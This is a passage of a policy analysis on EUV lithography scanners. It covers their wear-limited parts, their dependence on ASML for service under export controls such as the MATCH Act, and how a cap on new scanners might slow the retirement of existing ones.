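### The mirrors that form the image

After the opening, the light meets about ten more mirrors. Those in the illuminator shape the beam and direct it onto the mask, and those in the projection optics shrink the mask's pattern onto the wafer. Zeiss, the German optics company, makes both sets. Each mirror reflects at most about 70 percent of the light, so only about 2 percent of what enters reaches the wafer. Van Kampen calculates that if every mirror reflects 1 percent less, the scanner loses 10 percent of its output. Either a fifth of an atomic layer of tin or five atomic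 layers of carbon is enough to cause that.

Molecules from traces of oil, plastic and other organic matter left in the vacuum settle on the mirrors, and EUV light turns them into a hard carbon film. The light also splits water vapour, freeing oxygen that oxidises each mirror's protective cap, typically a thin layer of ruthenium. Van Kampen explains that carbon growth levels off in strong light, once every molecule that lands is turned to carbon, whereas oxidation keeps rising with the light's intensity. The main damage therefore tends to shift from carbon to oxidation as the light gets brighter. *Progress in EUV optics lifetime expectations*, written while ASML and Zeiss were developing their first trial machine, put the life of unprotected mirrors at a few hours.

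A cleaner vacuum helps but is not enough. Van Kampen gives an example in which carbon grows by about 0.01 nm a day. A 10 nm film absorbs roughly 5 percent of the light on each pass, and light passes through it twice at each mirror, so 1 nm absorbs about 1 percent. At this rate, the carbon on all the mirrors together would reduce the scanner's output by a tenth in a little over three months.

Hydrogen reverses much of the carbon buildup and oxidation on the mirrors. The scanner runs with a little hydrogen in its vacuum, and EUV light turns it into a weak plasma that converts carbon to methane and strips oxygen from the mirrors' metal cap. In ASML's tests, this removed a carbon spot about 4 nm thick. Hydrogen atoms also restored oxidised ruthenium, apart from some residue where the oxidation had gone deep. The cleaning happens during normal operation, so the owner loses no production time.

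Hydrogen has side effects, though. *Enabler for smaller, more powerful and energy-efficient microchips*, a Zeiss presentation (Pellegrin, 2026), lists hydrogen damage to the chemistry and crystal structure of materials among the problems under study. It also shows small test mirrors from an illuminator. Those exposed to EUV light developed tiny white dots, and their silicon had fully oxidised, while an unexposed sample still had some unoxidised silicon. We can't estimate a lifetime from the slides because they give neither the exposure time nor the loss of reflectivity.

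Cleaning can't fix some kinds of damage. Van Kampen warns that radiation passing through the coating can compact the glass beneath, which would change the mirror's shape. A misshapen projection mirror blurs the pattern even if it reflects as much light as before.

These mirrors have no published service life. *Discharge-produced plasma extreme ultraviolet (EUV) source and ultra high vacuum chamber* (2014) reports that most optical elements were expected to last as long as the scanner. *Characterization of carbon contamination under ion and hot atom bombardment* (2014) cites several thousand hours for a standard mirror with cleaning, which is less than a year of continuous use. Experience since then supports the higher expectation. The oldest production scanners have been in service for about eight years, or some 70,000 hours, so their mirrors have far outlasted the lower figure unless ASML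 has replaced some without publicising it.

### Could the loss of the projection optics end a scanner's life?

The projection optics are the part most likely to limit how long a scanner lasts, but they aren't permanently built into the machine. Slides by Bihr (2022), a Zeiss engineer, show that Zeiss delivers them as a closed box, separate from the illuminator. By then Zeiss had delivered more than 180 optical systems for standard EUV scanners. ASML fits the box into the scanner's middle section, so it should be physically possible to replace it. Fomenkov and colleagues call the scanner's optical surfaces "very expensive to replace", which suggests that they can be replaced.

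Neither ASML's nor Zeiss's presentations describe anyone replacing or recoating projection mirrors at a chipmaker's factory. It may still have happened, since neither company has much reason to advertise such a repair. But recoating would almost certainly have to be done at Zeiss, because a projection mirror has to keep its shape to a fraction of a nanometre and then line up again with all the others, whereas a collector only has to gather light.

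Replacing the whole projection optics box is more plausible, if a spare exists. Zeiss has changed the optics with each generation, from the NXE:3400 to the 3600 and the 3800, partly so that they can withstand stronger light (Zeiss, 2024). An owner with a ruined 3400 box would need a stored spare, a new one built to an old design, or one taken from another scanner. The newest box might fit, but nothing published confirms this. High NA machines can't supply a replacement, because their larger aperture requires different mirrors.

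A small shield protects these mirrors from almost all the debris that flies straight from the plasma towards the opening, and the flow of hydrogen holds back much of the rest. Gradual dimming would slow a scanner long before making it useless. A sudden accident, such as a leak that contaminated every mirror at once, is more likely to put a scanner permanently out of use. A fire or flood could also do so by ruining so many modules that repair would cost more than the scanner was worth.

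### Stages, vacuum and frame

The stages that carry the mask and wafer do the hardest mechanical work. ASML specifies that the NXE:3800E can process at least 220 wafers an hour with 96 exposures on each, so the mask stage makes about 21,000 passes an hour. Maas and colleagues reported more than 50 million test cycles of the machine's top module without trouble. If each cycle is one pass, the test equals about 100 days of work at full speed, or 50 million of the roughly 1.8 billion passes the stage would make in ten years. The test should have exposed early faults, but it is weak evidence of how long the module will last.

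Both stages float on magnetic fields, so few large surfaces rub together. The parts most likely to wear are those that bend or touch something, such as cables, cooling hoses, wafer clamps and the robots that load wafers. ASML has not published lifetimes for them, but older scanners with similar parts have run for decades with repairs.

ASML builds the scanner from large modules, which makes these repairs easier. The NXE:3800E's bottom module contains the wafer stages and the wafer handler, and ASML's *TWINSCAN NXE:3800E* notes that the High NA machines use the same one. Sharing the module widens the market for its spare parts, which gives suppliers more reason to keep making them. Owners of older NXE models benefit only if the new module can be fitted to their machines.

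The vacuum pumps are ordinary industrial equipment by comparison, and a technician can overhaul or replace them. Vacuum engineers normally heat a chamber to drive out water, but van Kampen rules this out for a lithography machine because heat would damage the mirrors. After someone opens the chamber for a repair, water can therefore leave only slowly, which is a good reason to avoid opening the part of the scanner that holds the mirrors. This limits how often owners repair a machine but doesn't limit how long it can last. The steel frame has no obvious way to wear out.

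### When the parts are no longer made

A scanner can also stop working because a once-cheap part is no longer sold. Its control cabinets contain processors, memory and power components that their makers discontinue when larger customers stop buying them. The machine may run for years after that, until a circuit board fails and nobody can supply another. This kind of failure depends on time and the electronics market, so a lightly used scanner is almost as exposed to it as a busy one.

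Owners of ASML's older machines can get round the problem by having parts rebuilt. Neways, a Dutch electronics company, rebuilds control units for several generations of ASML steppers and scanners. Neways' *Refurbishment of ASML lithography control units* describes how technicians take each unit apart, repair and test the individual components, upgrade the unit to the latest specification, and test the reassembled whole before it returns to a factory. This can take half as long as making a new unit. Neways says it has rebuilt a "substantial number" of cabinets but does not give a count.

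Electronics can be repaired only while replacement components are available. When they are not, an engineer has to find stored stock, salvage old boards or design a new board that behaves like the old one, as ASML did for the PAS 5500. Software does not wear out, but it may rely on a particular processor or on the timing of a particular circuit, so a new board can require new code and a long round of tests. An EUV scanner has much more electronics and software than a PAS 5500. But ASML still builds EUV machines, so it has current designs, test equipment and engineers who know them. If a cap stopped production, ASML would gradually lose that advantage.

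### Parts that return, and parts that don't

ASML reused 90 percent of the parts returned from customers and its own factories in 2025, up from 88 percent in 2024, according to its *Reporting on sustainable long-term value creation*. For example, ASML and its supplier Lamers can rebuild a module that controls gas flows in DUV scanners to as-new quality, saving €40,000 to €50,000 each time.

If every returned part had a 90 percent chance of going back into a machine, a part would be used ten times on average before being discarded. The real figure for worn parts may be lower. ASML's rate covers DUV as well as EUV, and it includes parts from ASML's factories that may never have worn. Where it reports the rate, ASML also does not explain whether it counts pieces, weight or value.

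Even if most used collectors could be restored, the fleet would need new ones every year. If the 314 EUV scanners in operation fired continuously and their owners replaced each collector after 46 days, the fleet would use about 2,500 collectors a year. If each collector lasted one trillion pulses, it would use about 500. Both figures are high because real sources pause between exposures. If technicians could restore nine in ten collectors, the fleet would still need between 50 and 250 new ones a year.

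A scanner's physical life therefore depends more on the supply of replacement parts than on its age. An owner who can replace every module as it fails could in principle run the machine indefinitely, though a cap might or might not count it as the same machine. If deliveries of droplet generators and collectors ended, the scanner would probably stop within months of using up its spares, even if its projection optics, stages and frame still worked perfectly.

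## Could an EUV scanner keep running without ASML?

Without ASML's support, an EUV scanner would probably stop within months, once its owner had used up the spare parts. ASML has never publicly stopped supporting an EUV customer, so there is no direct evidence of how long a scanner would last. The closest comparison is China, where chipmakers run several hundred immersion DUV scanners and where the United States and the Netherlands have restricted ASML's support.

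### What ASML does after the sale

A new scanner arrives in pieces, and ASML's engineers assemble it in the customer's factory, align its modules and calibrate it. ASML then keeps engineers at or near the large EUV plants to do planned maintenance, trace faults, install software updates and help the chipmaker tune the scanner for new products.

No two modules are quite identical, so engineers who replace one have to measure how the new module differs from the old and correct for the difference in the scanner's software. Until they do, the scanner may print sharp patterns in slightly the wrong place and ruin the layer. An owner working alone would need ASML's calibration tools, procedures and software access as well as its parts.

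Moving a scanner means repeating most of the installation. In *How the ASML China EUV saga points to tougher reality*, Liu (2026) describes machines that travel in large cargo planes and need extensive installation and calibration on arrival. This fits ASML's claim that customers cannot move an EUV scanner without its help. An owner could presumably transport the parts alone, but getting the scanner to print again would be much harder.

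ASML earned €8.2 billion from service and upgrades in 2025, at a gross margin of 51 percent, up from 48 percent in 2024. These sales grew 26 percent, which ASML attributes to a larger installed base, heavier use of some customers' machines and more upgrades of NXE scanners. ASML (2026) reported another €2.49 billion for the first quarter of 2026 and €2.76 billion for the second, together nearly two-thirds of the total for 2025. The figures cover every kind of machine ASML sells and don't separate repairs from optional upgrades, so we can't use them to calculate what it costs to keep one EUV scanner running.

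### Remote contact and remote shutdown

EUV scanners are constantly connected to ASML, which lets specialists diagnose faults remotely. ASML also uses AI for machine diagnostics, which it says can make preventive maintenance more efficient. An owner who lost the connection would have to find faults without those specialists or whatever ASML has learned from several hundred similar machines.

The connection may also let ASML switch off a scanner. In May 2024 Bloomberg reported, citing unnamed sources, that ASML had assured Dutch officials it could remotely disable TSMC's EUV scanners if China invaded Taiwan. The same sources said the scanners need so much upkeep that they soon stop working without ASML's spare parts.

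No public account explains how a remote shutdown would work, so it's unclear whether an owner could prevent one by disconnecting the scanner. Disconnecting could work if ASML has to send a command, but if the scanner needs regular permission from ASML to keep running, it would only make the scanner shut down sooner. ASML would notice that the scanner was offline but couldn't tell whether it was still printing. Withholding parts is slower than a remote shutdown but requires no access to the machine.

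### Existing limits on service in China

The United States first restricted servicing in October 2022, when the Commerce Department barred "US persons", including American citizens, permanent residents and companies, from supporting advanced chip production at Chinese plants without a licence. The rule covered servicing even where the equipment was outside American jurisdiction, and ASML told its American employees to stop serving customers in China. A year later the department exempted individuals working for companies headquartered in the United States or certain allied countries, including the Netherlands. ASML could then use its American engineers in China again, subject to the other controls.

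The Netherlands has required export licences for ASML's NXT:2000i and more capable immersion scanners since September 2023, and for the older NXT:1980i since September 2024. Such controls can also cover parts and software, so ASML may need a licence to support a scanner it sold years earlier. In August 2024, Bloomberg reported that the Dutch government would probably let some of ASML's licences for service and spare parts in China expire at the end of the year.

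ASML continued to service scanners in China on a large scale, whatever happened to those licences. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) puts the usual estimate of the service revenue ASML could lose there at $1 billion to $1.5 billion. Most scanners in China probably still have ASML's help, so China is only a partial test of whether scanners can run without their maker.

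The House Select Committee on the CCP's *Selling the Forges of the Future* found that some controls on advanced DUV equipment covered only particular Chinese companies, so others could still import it. If a restriction on spare parts had the same gap, it would be easy to evade, because the companies that could still import a collector or a circuit board could pass it on much more easily than a scanner.

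### The MATCH Act

In April 2026, American legislators tried to close such gaps with the *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), known as the MATCH Act. As introduced, it would have required a licence for all servicing at "covered facilities", and officials would have had to refuse that licence. According to the Office of Senator Andy Kim, one of the sponsors, these facilities would include every plant run by five Chinese companies: the memory makers CXMT and YMTC, the contract chipmakers SMIC and Hua Hong, and Huawei. The bill also covered other advanced chip plants in China, but exempted existing plants that foreign companies own and operate.

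Its definition of servicing covers nearly everything ASML does after a sale, including installation, calibration, repair, software updates, training, troubleshooting and maintenance advice, whether in person or remote. Allied governments would have 150 days to adopt matching controls. If they did not, the United States would claim jurisdiction over foreign equipment containing any controlled American content or chips made with American technology, which would include nearly all complex machines.

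Michael Baumgartner, the bill's sponsor in the House, offered a milder text later that month. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026) gives allies 240 days and still requires a licence for servicing, but the main provision no longer requires officials to refuse one. A later clause makes the change less clear by requiring officials to certify that they review service licences "under the same standard". This could mean the presumption of denial that applies to exports, or just that American and allied officials must treat applications alike.

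The substitute is also stricter on parts than on labour. Sending a spare part to a covered plant is an export, and exports still face a presumption of denial. So an ASML engineer might get permission to repair a scanner in Shanghai but not to bring the part it needs.

By early December 2026 the Act was close to becoming law but had not passed. Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that congressional leaders had approved adding it to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. She also reported that negotiators had softened the service provisions, so that ASML would need American permission to service restricted machines but would not be banned from doing so. How much this helps Chinese chipmakers will depend on how often officials grant permission and on whether the final text treats parts as strictly as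 the April substitute did.

The Dutch government opposes the Act. It told Politico in November that the Act's reach over ASML's sales to China was unacceptable between partners (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). It would rather decide on licences case by case (IO+, 2026, *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls*).

### How fast do scanners fail without their maker?

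Supporters of the Act expect a cut-off to work quickly. FDD Action (2026), a Washington advocacy group, claims that tighter export rules and an end to servicing could make Huawei's existing fleet obsolete "within a few years". IO+ reports that without ASML's maintenance, Chinese fabs would face falling yields (the share of chips on a wafer that work) within 12 to 18 months. Neither supports its figure with failure records, so both are best treated as guesses.

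The two claims could both be true, because they describe different kinds of failure. A poorly maintained scanner usually loses precision before it stops working. Yields then fall first on the layers that need the most precise alignment, especially where a chipmaker uses multi-patterning. The owner can move the scanner to easier layers and keep using it for years. A service ban could therefore make a scanner useless for AI chips long before it stopped running.

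The size of China's fleet is better documented than its condition. The Centre for Technology and Statecraft, a Washington group, estimates that Chinese chipmakers imported 343 immersion scanners from ASML between 2012 and early 2026, not counting those at foreign-owned plants in China. The Tom's Hardware article *China stockpiled 343 immersion DUV tools for advanced chipmaking* reports that about 270 of them are NXT:1980i machines, which can make 7 nm chips through multi-patterning. The centre wants governments to ban all sales of immersion scanners to China and restrict replacement parts and maintenance for those already in advanced plants.

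Tom's Hardware finds the total plausible but questions some of the details. The centre estimates that Chinese companies bought about 90 NXT:1980i scanners in 2024 and 89 in 2025. They would then have bought around 70 percent of the immersion scanners ASML sold in those years, and ASML's published accounts can't confirm that. The estimate counts imports, and nobody has established how many of the scanners are running.

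If the yearly figures are roughly right, more than half of these scanners are less than three years old. Even a complete record of their breakdowns would therefore show little about how they perform when old. It would mainly show how a young fleet performs while ASML still helps maintain much of it.

The Chinese chipmakers CXMT and YMTC have prepared for a cut-off by stockpiling DUV scanners, enough for three years of expansion according to IO+. They could instead use the stored scanners for spare parts to keep existing machines running longer. How much longer would depend on which parts fail, since each stored scanner could supply only one replacement projection lens.

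Chinese plants are also improving the scanners they already have. Tom's Hardware's *China is squeezing more life out of ASML's older DUV tools* describes upgrades that raise the accuracy, stability and throughput of machines designed for older nodes. The American Enterprise Institute urges governments to restrict such upgrades as well as purchases. If Chinese engineers did the work with parts from other suppliers, the upgrades would be strong evidence of independence from ASML. But ASML also sells upgrades, and its involvement would suggest that the plants still depend on it.

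Independent repair is possible for some parts. A Chinese company could copy Neways' approach to repairing control units and extend it to pumps and robots, although Neways works within ASML's supplier network. Lenses and precision stages would be much harder to repair.

Two Chinese memory makers lost support from American toolmakers, with different results. In October 2018 the American government cut Fujian Jinhua off from American suppliers while it was still preparing its first plant for production. The suppliers withdrew their engineers within days, and the plant stalled before reaching volume production. YMTC lost on-site support from American toolmakers in October 2022, but it kept producing and later introduced more advanced chips. It already had a working process and experienced staff, and it probably still had ASML's support for its scanners. The comparison suggests that an established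 plant can cope with losing some suppliers, but it is weak evidence about how a plant would cope without ASML.

This evidence suggests that a DUV fleet could run for several years without ASML, but that its precision would decline and its operators would strip a growing number of machines for parts.

### Why an EUV scanner would probably stop sooner

An EUV scanner uses up parts much faster. Suppose that a droplet generator lasts 1,000 hours, as in 2019, and that an owner has four spares for each scanner plus the one already installed, which is half worn. The scanner can then run for

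4.5 × 1,000 hours = 4,500 hours

or about six months of continuous work. An owner who shut down three-quarters of its scanners and pooled the spares could run the rest for about two years. Newer generators may last longer, and ASML doesn't publish how many spares its customers hold, so the real figures could differ a good deal.

Stripping retired scanners for parts would help less with EUV than it does with DUV. A lens or stage from a retired DUV scanner may last for many years in another machine. A retired EUV scanner also yields durable modules like these, but its droplet generator and collector are already partly worn and will soon wear out in another scanner. Few EUV scanners have been decommissioned, so owners would also run out of machines to strip quickly.

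Outside help is also scarcer for EUV scanners than for DUV scanners. The Japanese company Gigaphoton competes with an ASML subsidiary to supply lasers for DUV scanners, but no other company makes a production EUV source that could replace ASML's. Thousands of engineers outside ASML have worked on older DUV machines, while people with deep experience of EUV are concentrated at ASML, its suppliers and a handful of chipmakers.

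EUV owners have one advantage over most Chinese fabs because they include the world's most capable chipmakers. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that ASML offers joint service contracts under which customers such as TSMC do some routine maintenance themselves. TSMC could probably learn to restore collectors, and might eventually have some parts made elsewhere. But the existing stock of droplet generators might last only months, so a sudden cut-off would probably stop most scanners before a new supplier could design, build and test a replacement.

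### Is withdrawing service worth it?

Withdrawing service gives governments power over machines already outside their control. A ban on parts could gradually make China's 343 immersion scanners less useful, which a ban on new sales would not do. The threat alone may influence an owner if the owner believes the government will carry it out and will restore service in return for better behaviour.

ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, told reporters in October 2026 that the MATCH Act would speed up China's development of machines competing with ASML's (Zhang, 2026, *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive*). ASML has an interest in making this argument, since it expects China to provide about 20 percent of its 2026 sales. IO+ reports Dassen's estimate that a full servicing ban could cut ASML's revenue by 14 to 15 percent. Based on the company's 2026 forecast, that would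 be more than €6 billion, several times its service revenue from China, so the estimate almost certainly includes lost sales of new machines.

Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised* reports the view of a lithography veteran, who writes as Lithos Graphein, that unserviced scanners would probably pass to Shanghai Aishengna, a state-owned Chinese lithography company. It could hire ASML's local staff, take the scanners apart and study their data. This is plausible because a service ban would put experienced engineers out of work in the same cities as the scanners they used to service. The ban would also give Chinese chipmakers one less reason to keep ASML's competitors away from their machines.

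But China was trying to build its own scanners well before the American export controls. CSIS's *Breakthroughs or Boasts?* traces the effort to a national science plan. CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* lists Chinese targets for domestic immersion scanners before 2025 and EUV scanners before 2030. John Moolenaar, a Republican sponsor of the MATCH Act, argues that Beijing will use ASML's machines to build its own industry whatever the West does. If he is right, continued service would earn ASML some revenue and might delay Chinese competition, but would not prevent it.

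Chinese production is still far too small to replace the imported fleet. China planned to build around five immersion scanners in 2026 and 20 in 2027, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*. Even if all 25 worked as well as ASML's, they would equal only about 7 percent of the 343 imported scanners. Spare parts are easier to make, so a company that can't yet build a competitive scanner may still be able to make many of the parts that wear out in another company's.

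Both sides are therefore partly right. Withdrawing service is most effective when a machine fails before its owner can find substitutes. Such an early failure is uncertain for DUV machines, whose owners might have several years, and much more likely for EUV machines.

But no EUV scanners are in China. Most are in Taiwan, South Korea, the United States and Japan, whose governments would probably belong to any agreement on a cap. Withdrawing service would therefore mainly be a way to enforce the agreement against its own members. The ability to do so would also give the Netherlands, and the United States through its influence over ASML, great power over everyone else's chip production. Other members might want a guarantee of supply before they accepted a cap.

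### Keeping the parts coming under a cap

A ban on new scanners would stop the fleet from growing, whereas a ban on parts and service could shut down most of it within a year or two. Negotiators could ban parts by accident. The MATCH Act counts components as equipment, so a cap that borrowed its definition could block deliveries of collectors and droplet generators along with complete scanners. A cap meant to preserve the existing fleet would need to explicitly exempt replacement parts, while preventing owners from using them to build more scanners.

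ASML and its suppliers would need the capacity to make parts as well as permission. Demand for parts that wear out quickly would remain high even if ASML built no more scanners, so the business of making them could probably support itself.

The modules that rarely fail are a bigger problem. ASML can build around 65 standard EUV scanners in 2026, and each needs a set of projection optics from Zeiss. ASML plans to raise its capacity by 30 percent in 2027 and is considering another 30 percent for 2028, which would allow about 110 scanners a year. If 1 percent of today's 314 scanners needed new projection optics each year, owners would order about three sets. Zeiss could hardly keep the same factory and staff busy with so few orders, and the skills would be hard to recover once the staff had left.

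Owners could reduce the risk by stockpiling rare modules before production ended. This would work best for parts that store well and fit several models. Owners would have to guess which parts will fail over the next twenty years, and a large stock of complete modules would also make it easier to build an undeclared scanner.

The alternative is to pay ASML and Zeiss to keep small production lines open. Sales of new machines of all kinds made up three-quarters of ASML's revenue in 2025, and they help pay for the engineers and suppliers who also support older machines. A cap would end the income from new EUV machines. ASML could raise its service prices, and chipmakers with no other source of EUV capacity would probably pay. But with a monopoly on parts, ASML could charge almost as much as a scanner earns, so governments might have to regulate the price as well as guarantee the supply.

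## Would owners stop retiring scanners if they could not buy new ones?

As long as parts and service are available, owners retire EUV scanners mainly by choice, usually because they could make more money with a newer machine in the same space. A cap on new machines would remove that reason. Owners would then keep nearly every scanner that still covered its running costs, and would pay for repairs that are not worthwhile today.

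### The owner's calculation

An owner who keeps a scanner for another year forgoes interest on the money a sale would bring, and the resale price falls in the meantime. The scanner also takes up cleanroom space in which a newer machine could be earning money. Keeping it is worthwhile if

V − C > rP + D + A

V is the revenue the factory would lose over the year without the scanner, less the cost of the other production steps. C is the scanner's running costs, r the interest rate, P the resale price and D the fall in that price over the year. A is what a newer machine would earn in the same space after its own capital cost. The original purchase price is left out because it is spent whether or not the owner keeps the scanner.

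Here is an example with invented figures. A scanner's output is worth €50 million a year and its running costs are €15 million, so keeping it earns €35 million a year. A newer model in its place would earn €45 million a year after capital costs. The owner would therefore gain €10 million a year by replacing the old scanner, even if it had no resale value. If it could be sold for €60 million, the case for replacing it would be stronger, because keeping it would cost another €16 million a year, made up of €6 million in forgone interest at 10 percent and a €10 million fall in its resale price.

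If a cap rules out the newer model, A drops to zero. The owner then compares earnings of €35 million with a cost of €16 million, and keeps the scanner unless someone offers a high price for it. If the scanner could earn €35 million a year for ten more years and would then be worthless, those earnings are worth about €215 million today at 10 percent interest, and the owner should refuse any lower offer. A chipmaker that offered more would presumably have more profitable work for the scanner, so the scanner would stay in use after the sale.

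The owner could also tolerate a lot of wear. If running costs rose by €2 million every year, they would take more than 17 years to reach the €50 million that the output is worth. If the newer model were on sale, the same owner would replace the scanner immediately.

### What chipmakers do with older EUV scanners now

The best public evidence comes from TSMC, which has recently been moving machines from one process to another. In April 2026 its chief executive, C.C. Wei, told analysts that TSMC was continuing to convert 5 nm tools to 3 nm production in Tainan (*Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call*, 2026). He repeated this in July, and Evertiq's *TSMC to build another 3nm fab in Tainan* (2026) reported in October that the conversion was still under way. It had begun by mid-2024, when TSMC listed the cost of converting tools from 5 nm to 3 nm among the items reducing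 its profit margin, according to StatementDog's transcript of that quarter's results call, *台積電 ADR (TSM) 2024 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2024).

Wei did not say which kinds of machine TSMC was converting, but they very probably include scanners, because both processes depend on EUV and ASML offers its NXE:3600D for both. TSMC also shares capacity among its 7, 5 and 3 nm lines. The Decoder's *AI chips are pushing everything else off TSMC's most advanced production lines* (2026), citing the research firm SemiAnalysis, reports that TSMC has moved some process layers to other plants to get more 3 nm wafers from its existing equipment.

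The older lines remain very profitable. The 5 nm process brought in 33 percent of TSMC's wafer revenue in the second quarter of 2026, more than any other process, according to TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026). In April its finance chief, Wendell Huang, told analysts that margins are generally very high once TSMC has fully depreciated a process's equipment. The end of depreciation brings in no extra cash, but margins that high suggest that V is far larger than C for older processes.

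TSMC does close plants when it has a better use for the space. It plans to wind down Fab 2, which handles 6-inch wafers, and Fab 5, which handles 8-inch wafers, and to use the space to support leading-edge production. Wei said TSMC could fully supply its existing customers without them. Closing the plants can make sense even if both are profitable, as long as the space would earn more in its new use.

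Owners have decommissioned 26 EUV scanners, but with demand this strong, they have little reason to retire a working production scanner unless a better one is ready to replace it.

### Scarcity makes each scanner worth more

A cap would also raise the value of every scanner in the fleet. While chipmakers can order new machines, the price of a new one limits what anyone will pay for an old one. In the invented example, other chipmakers offer only €60 million for a scanner that could earn €35 million a year, because they too have a better use for their space. After a cap, they would compete for the existing machines, and the price could rise towards €215 million.

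Higher chip prices would raise the scanner's earnings further. If a shortage raised the value of its yearly output by 20 percent, from €50 million to €60 million, and running costs stayed at €15 million, its yearly earnings would rise by 29 percent, from €35 million to €45 million.

The 2026 market is a mild preview of a cap, because new scanners are already scarce. The Business Times' *ASML extends chipmaking dominance as customers embrace High NA*, a Reuters report from September, describes ASML's standard EUV scanners as "all but sold out through 2027" at about $200 million each. ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, summed up one large customer's tone as a request for more machines, faster. In October ASML said it would not be able to meet all demand in 2027 or 2028, even after its planned expansion, and that some customers already wanted to place orders for 2029 and 2030, according to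 CNA's *Chip tool giant ASML nudges up outlook as AI-driven demand outruns supply* (2026).

Customers are responding partly by upgrading their machines. Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity* (2026) puts ASML's revenue from service and upgrades at €3.29 billion for the third quarter of 2026, about €400 million above the company's forecast, largely because of demand for upgrades that raise output. Under a cap, upgrades would be almost the only way to add EUV capacity, and an owner who has just paid for an upgrade has another reason to keep the scanner.

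Prices may already be rising. The same article reports revenue of $4.59 billion from 17 EUV scanners in the quarter, an average of $270 million. If one was a High NA machine at $400 million, the other 16 averaged about $262 million, well above Reuters' figure of $200 million. However, Reuters gave a round number, and the average depends on which models and options customers chose.

However, TSMC told investors in July that it foresaw no bottleneck to its expansion, because it arranges equipment with suppliers well in advance. The shortage may therefore be worse for chipmakers that ordered late. SemiAnalysis also points to constraints besides scanners, including the time needed to build and equip cleanrooms and a shortage of memory chips. If other inputs are scarce too, their suppliers will take part of any rise in chip prices, and scanner owners will gain less.

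A cap could also raise the value of existing scanners more than a sold-out order book does. A chipmaker that expects a new scanner in 2029 will pay a limited amount to avoid the wait, but under a cap the wait might never end. However, today's prices reflect exceptional demand for AI chips. An agreement that capped scanners and banned large AI training runs, as the MIRI draft would, might reduce that demand and therefore the value of the machines.

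### Rules that spared old cars and power plants

Governments have often imposed strict standards on new equipment while exempting equipment already in use, which economists call vintage-differentiated regulation. It is the closest well-studied parallel to a cap on new scanners, because both make existing machines more attractive relative to new ones.

*The Effects of Vintage-Differentiated Environmental Regulation* (Stavins 2005) reviews the American evidence and sets out a simple model. A firm buys a machine if the total revenue it expects over the machine's working life, minus maintenance and discounted for interest, at least equals the purchase price. Maintenance costs rise with age, and in a competitive industry the firm should run the machine until a year's maintenance costs as much as the machine brings in. If a rule makes new machines more expensive, revenue per machine must rise before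 anyone will buy a new one. Old machines earn that higher revenue too, so their owners can afford more maintenance and retire them later.

The 1981 American limits on carbon monoxide and nitrogen oxides made new cars more expensive, which gave owners a reason to keep old ones. Howard Gruenspecht (1982) calculated the effect by combining a separate figure for the added cost with his own estimates of how new-car sales and the scrapping of old cars respond to prices. Stavins reports his result that the limits lowered new-car sales by 2 to 5 percent over their first five years. Because people kept older, dirtier cars longer, carbon monoxide emissions were about 1 percent higher over the first four years than without the limits, and hydrocarbon emissions were up to 2 percent higher. Nitrogen oxides fell throughout. Owners still scrapped their old cars eventually, and after six years all three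 pollutants were below the level expected without the limits.

Power plants last longer than cars, so their owners can put off retiring them for longer. Michael Maloney and Gordon Brady (1988) compared American power plants across places and over time, allowing for other influences, and found less investment in new plants where air-quality regulation was stricter. They concluded that regulation had delayed the retirement of old plants. Stavins reports that the link was statistically significant but does not give its size. Nelson, Tietenberg and Donihue (1993), using different data, found that environmental regulation raised the age of plants by more than 22 percent between 1969 and 1983. Plants that would otherwise have averaged 15 years old, for example, would have averaged more than 18.

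Becker and Henderson (2000) found a similar pattern in manufacturing from 1963 to 1992. In the several industries they studied, stricter rules for new plants significantly reduced the number that opened. In organic chemicals, the exemption for old plants raised their survival rate and kept some in business that would otherwise have been unprofitable.

The most precise estimate comes from used cars. *Vehicle Scrappage and Gasoline Policy* (Jacobsen and van Benthem, 2015) measured how the scrapping of a car model responds to its resale price. It used American registrations and used-car prices from 1999 to 2009, and counted a car as scrapped when it disappeared from the register. Repair costs can affect both resale prices and scrapping, so a simple comparison of the two could mislead. The paper therefore used changes in resale prices caused by changes in the price of petrol. When petrol becomes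 more expensive, fuel-efficient used cars gain value relative to less efficient ones, while the cost of repairing either stays about the same.

They found an elasticity of about −0.7, so a 10 percent rise in a car's value reduces its scrap rate by about 7 percent. For the average vehicle in their data, the yearly rate would fall from 5.5 to about 5.1 percent. In a model of the American car fleet, slower scrapping canceled 13 to 16 percent of the fuel savings regulators would expect from efficiency standards for new cars.

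Scrap rates responded most strongly to price among cars two to five years old, with an elasticity of −1.2, compared with −0.6 among those aged 10 to 19. Most owners of young cars scrap them only when something has gone badly wrong, such as a collision. Price still affects the scrap rate because somebody has to decide whether the wreck is worth repairing. Owners of some damaged scanners would face the same decision, so even accidental losses would probably become rarer as scanners gained value.

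### How far the comparison holds

These studies agree that exempting old equipment from a rule prolongs its use, but their effect sizes do not apply to scanners, because the rules they cover made new equipment more expensive, while a cap would make it unavailable. A driver in 1981 who thought used cars had become too expensive could still buy a new one, which limited used car prices. Under a cap, the price of used scanners would be limited only by substitutes, chiefly DUV multi-patterning, and by what customers will pay for the chips.

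If the price of a scanner rose from €60 million to €215 million, as in the invented example, an elasticity of −0.7 would imply about 60 percent fewer retirements. Jacobsen and van Benthem estimated that elasticity from much smaller price changes, so it is unreliable for one this large. Owners also retire cars and scanners for different reasons. People usually scrap a car when a repair would cost more than the car is worth, and the average 19-year-old car in Jacobsen and van Benthem's data was worth under $2,000. A chipmaker may remove a scanner that works perfectly because a better one is available. A cap would eliminate nearly all retirements of that kind, so total retirements could fall by much more than 60 percent. If most retirements resulted from parts that nobody could replace, the total would fall by much less.

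The analogy is weaker on maintenance. Any competent garage can keep an old car running, and many engineering firms can overhaul a boiler or turbine, but owners of EUV scanners depend on ASML for parts and service, however much they are willing to pay to keep a machine.

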